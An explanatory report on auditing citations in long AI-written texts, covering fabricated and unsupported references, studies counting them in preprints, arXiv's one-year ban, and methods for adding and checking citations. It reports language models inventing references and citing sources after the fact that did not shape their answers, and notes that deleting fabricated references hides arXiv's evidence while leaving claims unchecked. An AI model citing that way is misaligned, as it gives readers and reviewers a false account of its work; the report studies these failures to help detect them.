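# Auditing the citations in long AI-written text: adding missing sources and removing hallucinated ones

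## What a citation audit checks and what it may change

A citation audit checks the citations in a finished text against sources, then adds, moves or removes them. This report covers audits of long texts, such as reports, literature reviews and research papers, that a large language model wrote in whole or in part. Because a language model generates text by predicting which words plausibly come next, it can produce an ordinary-looking reference, with a surname from the field, a recent year and a title that fits the subject, for a publication that doesn't exist. A real reference may also be attached to the wrong sentence, or a statement that needs a reference may have none.

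An audit starts with the finished text, its citations and a source database. A source database is any collection in which the auditor can look up and read works, such as an index of scholarly papers, a folder of saved web pages or a company's own documents. The auditor may be a person, a program, a language model or several of these working in sequence. The audit produces the same text with revised citations, and a log of what the auditor looked at and decided for each claim. A claim is a statement in the text that a source could support or contradict. A sentence may contain several claims, and a question or a transition may contain none.

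### A made-up passage and its sources

The passage below is made up and serves as the example throughout. The numbers mark claims and the letters mark citations.

> (1) Airflow through the nose alternates between the nostrils [A]. (2) The sides switch about every 45 minutes [A]. (3) Richard Kayser described the cycle in 1895. (4) It continues during sleep [B]. (5) Most people never notice it. (6) People with a slow cycle catch fewer colds [C].

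The nasal cycle itself is real. Tissue inside the nose swells on one side and shrinks on the other, more air passes through the open side, and after a while the sides swap. The sources behind the letters are these:

- A stands for an article that gives two hours as the average time between switches and mentions that the cycle usually goes unnoticed. It merges two real publications into one to keep the example short. The average comes from Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle*, who had 33 healthy people wear a small airflow recorder for 24 hours. While they were awake, one nostril stayed dominant for 2.02 hours at a time on average. The remark about not noticing comes from *Nasal drug delivery devices*, a clinical review in which healthy people are "normally unaware" of the cycle.
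- B is fabricated. It has the form of a reference, and no such article exists.
- C is *Model demonstrates functional purpose of the nasal cycle*, a real modelling paper. Its account of the cycle deals with airflow, heat, water and mucus, and colds do not come up in it.

The database also holds two sources that the passage does not cite. D is *Numerical simulation of the influence of nasal cycle on nasal airflow*, whose introduction credits Kayser (by surname only) with discovering and naming the cycle in 1895. E is the clinical review again, for its statement that the cycle is present during sleep.

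### Four questions about one citation

People who ask whether a citation is "right" may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

The audit checks whether each cited source exists, which a search in the right index can usually settle. Citation B fails this check, so it is fabricated.

*Does the source support the claim?* A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source would agree that it contains what the writer claims. A shared subject is not enough. C is a real paper on the nasal cycle, but nothing in its account of the cycle backs the sentence about colds. A citation to a real source that does not support the claim beside it is an unsupported citation. A "hallucinated citation" is a model-written citation that is either fabricated or unsupported, though many writers use the term only for fabricated ones.

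*Is the claim true?* The cited source can't settle this alone, because it can be wrong or out of date, or can give one figure among several. For example, *Numerical simulation* supports the sentence "About 80% of people have a nasal cycle" because it contains that figure. But *Model demonstrates functional purpose of the nasal cycle* lists estimates that run from 20–40% of the population to over 80%. An auditor who had only the first paper would correctly label the sentence "supported", but the real share would still be uncertain. The paper on RARR, a 2022 system that adds sources to finished text, stresses this difference between support and truth. A true claim may also have no support in a particular database because nobody added the right work to it.

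*Did the writer use the source?* A cited source can exist and support a passage even if the writer didn't use it. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, describes how this can happen in search tools that retrieve papers and have a language model write an answer from them. The model may cite one retrieved paper for a passage whose reasoning came from another.

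An audit, as defined here, checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. It cannot establish whether the claim is true, because its verdict (the label it gives to a claim and its source, such as supported or contradicted) depends on the sources the auditor read. It also cannot establish which sources the writer used, because a finished text has no record of what its writer consulted. When an audit adds a citation, the writer probably did not use that source, since the auditor looked for it after the sentence was written. Readers can use the new citation to verify the claim, but they will be misled if they take it as an account of where the claim came from. This is a fair objection to adding citations afterwards, at least in settings where a reference also acknowledges a debt.

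Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking that it supports a claim. Looking up a title takes seconds. Judging support means obtaining the source, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the claim, and two careful people may still disagree about a borderline case. It makes sense to check existence first, since a source that does not exist cannot support anything. But as Tay points out about tools that guarantee real references, a database match proves that a paper exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it.

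### The five permitted actions

Once the auditor has a verdict, five actions are available.

| Action | When it applies | What happens to the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The cited source exists and supports the claim | It stays where it is |
| Add | The claim has no citation, and the database holds a source that supports it | The claim gains one |
| Repoint | The citation is wrong, and another source, or another page of the same source, supports the claim | The new citation replaces the old one |
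| Remove | The citation is wrong, and the search turns up no replacement | It goes, and the claim stays |
| Leave uncited | The claim has no citation, and the search turns up no support | None appears, and the log records the search |

None of the five changes the wording of a claim. This restriction is deliberate, because an auditor who may also rewrite sentences can make nearly any citation fit by weakening the sentence until the source covers it, and the author may then sign a statement that nobody meant to make. When the sources contradict a claim, the auditor keeps its wording and records the problem in the log so that the author can correct the claim. An audited text can therefore still contain an error that the auditor has found, so whoever receives the text has to read the log too.

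When an auditor cannot find a source for a claim, leaving it uncited is better for the reader than attaching a loosely related reference, which hides the missing source and suggests that somebody checked. An auditor under pressure to produce a well-referenced text will still want to attach the nearest thing available, because an uncited claim can look like a failure of the audit. Deleting the claim would also be a mistake, because a failed search in one database is weak evidence that the claim is false.

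A useful log entry records the claim, the citation before and after the audit, the source passage the auditor relied on, the verdict and the action taken. A reviewer who can see the passage can check a decision in about a minute and reverse it if it is wrong.

Two measures describe the state of a text's citations before and after an audit:

- Citation precision is the share of citations in the text that support the claims they are attached to.
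- Citation coverage is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting one.

Removing bad citations raises precision but doesn't change coverage, which rises when good citations are added. Neither measure is very informative alone. For example, a text with thirty claims that need a source and only one citation, which is correct, has a precision of 100% and a coverage of about 3%.

### Fabricated references in 2.5 million papers

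*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count so far of fabricated citations in published texts. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three servers where researchers post work before peer review (arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science and law) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The paper conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. These count as fabricated citations in this report because the team tested only whether a work with the cited title exists.

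First the team searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open databases of scholarly work, and found a match for 95.1% of references. According to the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues counted two titles as a match if they differed by up to three single-character edits, if one began or ended with the other, or if the differences amounted to up to a tenth of their combined length. Next a language model set aside references to news articles, reports and other non-academic items, and re-extracted badly parsed titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally the team looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the work had its own record there or if at least three other records mentioned it. They required three because a fabricated reference can enter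 Google Scholar through the paper that cites it.

References that failed all three steps were still not all fabricated. Some were real works that the databases lacked, and others had garbled titles. Such failures were there before anyone used ChatGPT, at a fairly steady rate, and the study turns on this fact. Zhao and colleagues took the rate in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as their baseline and treated only the later excess as hallucinated. With *R* for the number of references in a month and *ε* for the excess rate, the estimated count is

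*N* = *R* × *ε*.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. SSRN had by far the highest rate, but because of its size, PubMed Central accounted for nearly two-thirds of the estimated citations that month (8,140 of about 12,700).

The same reasoning gives the chance that any one unmatched reference is fabricated. If *u* is the unmatched rate before ChatGPT, that chance is

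*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*),

with *ε* set to zero whenever it comes out negative. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the old rate was 0.4% and the excess is now 0.4% as well. Then half of the unmatched references are fabricated and half are real works that the search missed. This is harmless in a population estimate, which subtracts the misses. An audit of a single text has no baseline to subtract, and if it deleted every unmatched reference it would, on these numbers, throw out one genuine source for each fabricated one.

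To test the estimate, eight students searched the web, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In all four, the estimated share of fabricated references fell within the margin of error of the students' results. This is decent evidence for the method, though with 100 references per collection the margin is fairly wide.

Most of the remaining limitations lower the figure. Zhao and colleagues excluded the 18.2% of references that have no explicit title, and matching on titles misses references that pair a real title with the wrong authors or journal. But the total for the year could be too high if growth slowed in autumn 2025, because the data end that August and the team estimated the remaining months by fitting an exponential growth curve.

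A different method gives much smaller numbers. Tay reports a screening of PubMed Central by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, which identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that many in the same archive in one month. Topaz's team counted individual references identified as fabricated, while Zhao's measured a statistical excess, so the figures conflict less than they seem to, but each should be quoted with its method. Both studies show an increase. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

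For designing an audit, how fabricated references are distributed across papers probably matters more than their total number. Zhao and colleagues looked for a small group of papers full of them and did not find one. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references were unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 points. The typical case is a respectable-looking paper with one or two bad entries. An audit has to check the whole list, because checking five random references out of fifty would find a single fabricated one only 10% of the time.

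Existing checks let most of these references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically examine reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained after review by editors and referees.

All of this concerns only whether the cited papers exist. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims those papers don't contain is a more common problem and harder to detect, but their method cannot count such cases.

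### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model wrote. According to 404 Media, his examples were hallucinated references and stray remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary. He explained that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". The Next Web called the ban the first formal penalty of this kind from a major preprint platform.

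Dietterich announced the ban in a thread on X. Accounts of what happens after it ends differ slightly. Tay writes that a peer-reviewed venue must first accept any later submission. In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a less strict rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and "in a number of cases" arXiv will want peer-reviewed work from them, typically three papers, before it lifts all restrictions. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints, and it generally holds all co-authors responsible. It presents the ban as enforcement of its existing standards. Authors may still use language models, but they are responsible for whatever the models produce.

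The ban relies on fabricated references because they are easy to prove. Dietterich's examples don't include citing a real paper for something it does not contain, which would seldom count as incontrovertible evidence, since a human author can misread a paper too. Anyone who audits a manuscript before submission therefore has an incentive to simply delete the fabricated references. This removes the evidence that arXiv looks for but leaves the claims they were attached to in the paper, still unchecked. Those claims can then be identified only from the log.

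## Citing in a second pass compared with citing while writing

A language model can cite sources as it writes (generation-time citation), or a separate pass can add citations to the finished text (post-hoc citation). A citation audit is a post-hoc method, though it usually starts from text that already has some citations. Whether an audit is worth running depends on what a second pass can do that the writer could not.

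### What information each method has

When a model cites while writing, a program usually retrieves documents for the question, numbers them and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and produces citation markers the same way. When it picks a source, it has the question, the documents and the text so far, but not the sentences it has yet to write. If it was given no documents, it can cite only from what it retained from training.

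In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research agent must cite a source for every important conclusion and is told in its prompt that "an invalid citation is strictly worse than none". The GPT-5.4 agent in *CITECHOICE* (2026) could search up to 15 times per question before answering. It typically found 12 documents, cited six of them and placed 29 citation markers in its answer.

A post-hoc method adds citations after the text is finished. It can look at the whole text and run a separate search for each claim, then read the candidate sources and attach one that supports the claim. But it has no record of where a sentence came from unless somebody saved the documents the writer used.

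"Post-hoc" has another meaning in some of this literature. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses it for methods that use the model's internal signals to trace a finished answer to its sources. Those methods need access to the model, which someone auditing a finished document rarely has.

Systems that search before they write may still omit citations as they write. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) examined first drafts by deep-research agents, which search over many steps and then write a report. Of 11,241 pieces of draft text, six contained a web address and none had a citation marker, even though the agents had web addresses for everything they retrieved.

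### Anthropic's Citations feature

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a tool for citing while writing. The software splits a developer's PDFs or plain text into sentences, or the developer can supply text already divided into blocks. Claude, the company's model, receives these pieces along with the question. As it answers, it outputs citations in a fixed internal format, and the software converts each one into a pointer to a page range, a character range or a block. The software also extracts the cited passage, so the model does not have to retype it.

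Anthropic guaranteed in an earlier version of its documentation that the pointers are valid. Valid pointers rule out fabricated citations, but a citation may still not support its claim, and some claims may have no citation. In the current version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data to check that each value has a citation, and warns that a prompt demanding only JSON (a data format) may produce few citations or none.

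The performance figures come from the company and a customer. In its launch post, Anthropic (2025) reported up to 15% better recall than most custom-built alternatives. The financial software firm Endex reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to zero, a figure that combines a serious error with a cosmetic one. The post also describes the cited passages as the ones Claude uses to generate its response, but a pointer to a passage can't establish that Claude used it.

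### A comparison with a small model

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets:

- ALCE has general questions with fairly short source documents.
- LongBench-Cite has questions about long documents.
- REASONS has sentences from scientific papers, for which the method has to find the right citation.
- FEVER has short factual claims to verify.

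The experiments covered four versions of each approach: a plain prompt, a model trained for citing, a prompt with retrieval, and an "advanced" method with extra steps. For citing while writing, the advanced method reasons step by step over retrieved evidence. For citing in a second pass, it retrieves evidence, attaches citations and verifies them in several rounds. Nearly all the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters.

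Their "correctness" score combines precision *P*, the share of a method's citations that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the dataset's reference citations that the method found:

correctness = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

In this study, "coverage" is the proportion of citations in a reference answer key that appear in the response. This differs from coverage as defined earlier in this report, which counts claims that have a supporting source.

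| Dataset | Method | While writing: correctness / coverage | Post-hoc: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Advanced | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| ALCE | Retrieval | 32% / 34% | 34% / 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| LongBench-Cite | Retrieval | 17% / 58% | 9% / 78% |
| REASONS | Advanced | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |
| REASONS | Retrieval | 28% / 80% | 27% / 81% |
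| FEVER | Advanced | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |
| FEVER | Retrieval | 77% / 70% | 67% / 75% |

(The paper's discussion gives 75% for the advanced post-hoc correctness on FEVER, but 77% is what its own precision and recall figures produce.)

Saxena and colleagues conclude that high-stakes users should prefer citing in a second pass and keep citing while writing for work where precision matters most. The advanced rows for ALCE and FEVER fit that advice, but those methods differ in more than their timing. The retrieval rows compare timing more closely. In those rows, the two approaches are about equally correct on ALCE and REASONS, and citing while writing is more correct on the other two datasets. The second pass has higher coverage on all four. Retrieval sometimes made a larger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

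The coverage figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage in nearly the same way as recall, yet either score can be much higher than the other. The advanced post-hoc method had 32% recall and 75% coverage on ALCE, while the advanced generation-time method had 88% recall and 27% coverage on FEVER. The paper doesn't explain this. The plain post-hoc prompt's results are also odd, with 88% correctness on ALCE, twice the advanced method's score, but 4% on LongBench-Cite. That prompt is barely a second pass, because it asks the model to answer and insert citations in a single response.

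Two raters from a university library also judged 100 outputs for each method and dataset. They found hallucinated citations in 37% of post-hoc outputs and 41% of outputs that cited while writing. They judged every claim properly backed in 78% of post-hoc outputs and 69% of the others. The two post-hoc figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of those outputs must have had both full support and a hallucinated citation. This is probably because the raters counted a real source as hallucinated if it was outside the dataset's collection. Adding citations afterwards can still introduce many bad ones, though 37% is not the error rate of a good audit, because the averages include the plain prompts.

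### Stronger models and longer reports

The Saxena results probably don't carry over directly to 2026 systems, because Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current models and the answers were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro, cite segments of video and audio, both while writing and in a second pass. On questions about recognising what happens in a clip, the second pass raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of checkable sentences with a citation from 78% to 97%, and its citation quality (again a combination of precision and recall) from 65 to 67. On questions that needed more reasoning, quality fell from 67 to 44. The second pass tended to cite arbitrary segments for steps of an argument that nothing in the recording could support.

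On those reasoning questions, post-hoc citation lowered the overall score of all three Gemini models and raised that of all four Qwen models, which are open and cited poorly while writing. This suggests that part of the post-hoc advantage in the Saxena study may have come from a weak model's trouble with writing and citing at the same time. The evidence is limited because it comes from video rather than text, and each set had only 100 questions. But the error matters for any audit, because a second pass that has to cite every sentence will also cite inferences that have no source.

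Results on text with small models are also mixed. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested a pure second pass that matches the sentences of a finished answer to documents. It was the best method at picking the right document on two of three question sets, but one of those sets averaged only 1.6 documents per question, so choosing the right one was not hard. On biomedical questions, it scored 47, against 58 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that cited while writing.

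Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors in long reports through three open deep-research systems, in which several agents pass notes to one another (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*). In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of these were statements that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation that the notes contained or relying on a note that had none.

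An audit could repair a dropped citation fairly easily, because the source is still in the notes. Changing how the system writes helped only modestly. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it raw source excerpts instead of another agent's notes, which raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5%. Their breakdown of errors is approximate, because it relies on a language model whose labels matched those of human judges on 76% of 50 test sentences.

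### Sources that agree with a sentence but did not shape it

The main objection to post-hoc citation is that the added source may have played no part in producing the sentence. For example, the model may have written from memory claim 3 of the nasal-cycle passage, about Kayser, and an audit could still attach source D to it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement. The citation is faithful only if the source was also among the documents the model retrieved and had a causal influence on the statement. By this definition, citations that a later search adds are "unfaithful to the model by design".

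Citing while writing does not guarantee faithfulness either. A model may produce an answer from memory and then cite whichever document seems to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They tested for it with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere that was trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered questions from Google users with five Wikipedia passages in its input, and cited them.
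2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens long, and appended it to a different document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the same phrase.

A few words without context are poor grounds for a citation. Yet when the planted phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract overstates this result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The test measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that came from memory.

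Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control that the original lacked. They ran the same input without the planted words and subtracted:

effect = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | not planted).

For relevant but uncited passages, the effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on web text. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, because their citation rate after planting would look alarming on its own. If a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the model cited 79–90% of these passages after planting, but 100% without planting, because the researchers had selected passages that were already cited. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents showed no improvement.

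In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. A careful support check should reject the new citation, because the summary doesn't mention the film and the four added words don't state the claim. But Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who looked up the citation would find the wording and be reassured. They also concede that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and one of them now contained those words.

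Another test removes sources instead of planting words. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, hid parts of a model's input and measured how much less probable its original answer became. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the documents their tracing method picked out had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the documents the model cited. For audio, the ratio was 3.1. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the cited documents had the larger effect. How well a model's citations reflect what it used therefore varies by model and type of material, and citing while writing doesn't guarantee that the two match.

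### When a reader needs the history

Someone who wants to verify the sentence about Kayser needs a source that contains the fact, whether or not the model learned it there. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that deep-research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence, and that a log of the agent's actions is not enough.

This reply works as long as the reader can judge whether a source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are complex enough that a reader may be unable to do so, and so it would help to know that the model actually relied on the source. A search that starts from a finished claim also favours sources that agree with it. If a database held ten articles that contradict a sentence and one that supports it, a careless second pass would cite only the one that supports it. A writer who had read all eleven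 would probably have written a different sentence. An audit can reduce this risk by recording contradicting sources, but whether it finds them depends on how it searches.

In some cases, the purpose of a citation is to show which sources the model used to write the text. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes a marketplace that pays publishers for their part in AI answers, and an outlet should not be paid merely because its article agrees with an answer. The paper lists three existing ways to measure a source's contribution: asking the model to cite, rerunning it with parts of the input changed, and reading its internal signals. All three require the model and its original input.

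History also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. An editor who learns of a retraction wants to find every sentence that depended on the retracted paper, but can't identify them from citations added later. History matters too for statements about the research itself, such as a review's account of which studies its authors read.

### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to have the model cite while it writes and then check its citations, as CiteFix does for answers based on retrieved documents. Anthropic's citation agent and the literature-review system OpenScholar also work on an existing draft.

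Yeginbergen and colleagues combine both methods within one citation. The model names a document and quotes a passage as it writes, and if the quotation is slightly off, a program looks for the closest passage in that document. This repair step raised the Qwen model's match with the reference passages from 13 to 62 out of 100 on one question set, but lowered that of Google's Gemma from 29 to 21 on the biomedical questions, so it needs testing on the material it will be used for.

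*MegaMem* (2026) restricts the second pass to the limited set of documents from which the model wrote its answer. A separate module picks out the ones that directly support the claims. This module reduced the average number of documents reported per answer from 5.00 to 2.31, while the quality of the answers stayed the same. The restriction doesn't prove that the model used the documents the module picks, only that it had them when it wrote the answer.

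An audit can use part of this design if someone has kept the writer's documents. The auditor searches those first and goes to a wider database only for claims that remain unsupported. The log records where each new citation came from. It would list D as coming from the wider database, because nothing indicates that the writer of the nasal-cycle passage had it.

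## Splitting the text into claims that can be checked

An audit starts by splitting the text into a list of claims, so that the auditor can search for and judge each one separately. Sentences are often too large to check as single claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke up short biographies written by ChatGPT and counted 4.4 facts per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others. A yes-or-no verdict on such a sentence is wrong about some of its facts, and a verdict of "partly supported" does not identify which facts lack support.

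### From sentences to claims

Claimify, a tool from Microsoft Research, follows one of the clearest published procedures. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe three steps that a language model carries out on each sentence, with neighbouring sentences as context:

1. Selection: the model discards the sentence if nothing in it is checkable. If only part of it is, the model keeps that part.
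2. Disambiguation: the model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible reading, and settles on one if most readers of the context would agree on it.
3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into claims and decontextualises them, which means rewriting each one so that a person can understand it without the surrounding text.

Unlike a fact-checker, an auditor still needs the original sentence after splitting it into claims, because a citation may have to go back into it. Each claim therefore needs a record of the words it came from and the citations attached to them. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks and repairs page citations, uses ordinary code to extract the citation markers, including page ranges, grouped citations and footnotes, and to pair each claim with each page it cites. Using code is sensible here because a language model may change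 a sentence when retyping it.

For the nasal-cycle passage, the list looks like this:

| Claim | Working copy | Citation in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airflow through the nose alternates between the nostrils. | A |
| 2 | [In the nasal cycle,] the sides switch about every 45 minutes. | A |
| 3 | Richard Kayser described the [nasal] cycle in 1895. | none |
| 4 | [The nasal cycle] continues during sleep. | B |
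| 5 | Most people never notice [the nasal cycle]. | none |
| 6 | People with a slow [nasal] cycle catch fewer colds [than people with a faster one]. | C |

The brackets mark words that the model inferred from the context, as in Claimify. They are useful because an inferred word can be wrong. In claim 6, for instance, the author never specified the comparison group. The working copy is only for searching and judging.

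Claimify drops a sentence when the context doesn't make its meaning clear. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that each company did both things or only one. It is right to avoid guessing, but the audit log should still list the sentence as unchecked, because its citation stays in the text and would otherwise appear to have passed.

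### How much context a claim needs

Decontextualising a claim can require adding missing context as well as replacing pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find him opposing regulation of health care, and the checker would then reject a sentence that was correct. But "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs no further description, because only one court fits.

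The Claimify paper tests whether context missing from an extracted claim changes the verdict on it. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the context allows, and the system searches for the short and full versions separately. The two verdicts are then compared with each other and with the evidence. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, against 78.2% to 78.4% for three other methods. About a fifth of claims fail with any of the four methods, which matters more here than the choice between them.

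Dropping context from a claim can be worse for a citation audit than for fact-checking. Suppose a text calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search may then find an article about a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions come out as supported, so the fact-checking score is unaffected, but an audit would attach an article about the wrong man. For 7.9% of Claimify's claims, both versions had support, but the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one.

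### Which claims need a source

A claim needs a source if a reader could reasonably want to verify it and a document could confirm or refute it. All six claims in the passage meet both conditions, but some statements in other texts are harder to classify.

An author's own opinion, such as "the nasal cycle is an elegant arrangement", has no source to find, and most splitters skip it. An opinion taken from someone else does need a source. Min and colleagues looked at 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search engine that writes answers with a language model, and judged five of them subjective. Often the system had copied a writer's view as if it were its own, as when a biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman repeated praise from a *Guardian* article. In that case, an auditor can check whether the *Guardian* writer said it, and should also note in the log that the text presents a borrowed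 opinion without attribution.

Common knowledge is harder to define. *SciClaims* (2025), which describes a system for analysing biomedical claims, includes a prompt telling the model to prefer new information over restatements of common knowledge. This saves work, but what counts as common knowledge depends on the readers. Metropolitansky and Larson avoid ranking claims by how much they deserve checking because they consider such rankings subjective. Claim 5 could be wrongly exempted because it reads like something everyone knows, but it is a statement about most people, and supporting it would require asking them. An auditor can safely exempt the claim that people have two nostrils. Anything less obvious should stay on the list, and the log should record the exemptions.

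An author may also draw a conclusion from facts stated earlier. Only the facts need sources, because a citation on the conclusion would credit the source with the author's idea. Grammar can make it hard to tell a reported fact from the author's conclusion. If a sentence says that John emphasised the support he got from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", either John or the author may be praising mentorship. Claimify treats the author's interpretation as uncheckable. An audit can log it as inference and check the facts it is based on. But if the author writes "studies show" before the conclusion, the sentence is a claim about studies and needs to cite them.

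An article usually doesn't support a claim of absence, such as "no trial has tested whether a slow cycle prevents colds", just by not mentioning such a trial. A source does support the claim if it reports a search that found nothing, as a systematic review might. A source that is supposed to be complete can also support the claim by not mentioning the thing. Min and colleagues rejected the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* because neither the actress's Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it, which is reasonable for film credits but would be a poor rule for most subjects. Without a source of either kind, the auditor leaves the claim uncited.

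### How atomic fact-checking scores developed

Most current splitters come from research on measuring how factual a model's writing is. Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short sentence with one piece of information. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people. A language model made a first split of each biography, which human annotators corrected, and other annotators compared every fact with English Wikipedia. For one text with *n* facts, of which the source supports *S*, the score is

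FActScore = *S* / *n*,

and a system's score is the average over all the texts it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data independently and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of labels for the three systems.

The formula assumes that support is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Min and colleagues say that the score does not suit debatable subjects or sources that often conflict. Many literature reviews cover such subjects or draw on such sources.

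Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version. Its best estimate for ChatGPT was 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. The average can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When the same method had to identify which facts lacked support, its combined score for precision and recall was only 70.5 out of 100. An accurate average is therefore not enough for an audit, which acts on individual verdicts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the method.

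A text can get a perfect FActScore by stating one correct fact and stopping. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, added a measure of how much a text says. It extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references, drops claims it considers irrelevant and checks the rest with several rounds of Google searches. Metropolitansky and Larson later reused its checking prompt because of its strong agreement with human annotators. Its score, F1@K, combines precision *P* with a recall *R* that depends on a target number of supported claims, *K*:

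*P* = *S* / *n*

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

In the nasal-cycle passage, the database supports claims 1, 3, 4 and 5, so *S* is 4 and *n* is 6. Precision, which is also the passage's FActScore, is 4/6 = 0.67. With *K* = 8, recall is 4/8 = 0.5 and F1@K is 0.57. Changing only *K*, to 4, raises recall to 1 and F1@K to 0.80, because *K* sets how many supported claims a text needs for full recall, and therefore how long it is expected to be.

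Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, kept F1@K and set *K* to the median number of claims that models produced for each kind of task. They objected mainly that older methods extract everything, including "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only claims that "describe a single *event* or *state*", with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns while splitting the sentence into claims.

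Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to pick the list with the least uncheckable content and, to save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without the step that removes irrelevant claims. They report, however, that this step also removed checkable claims.

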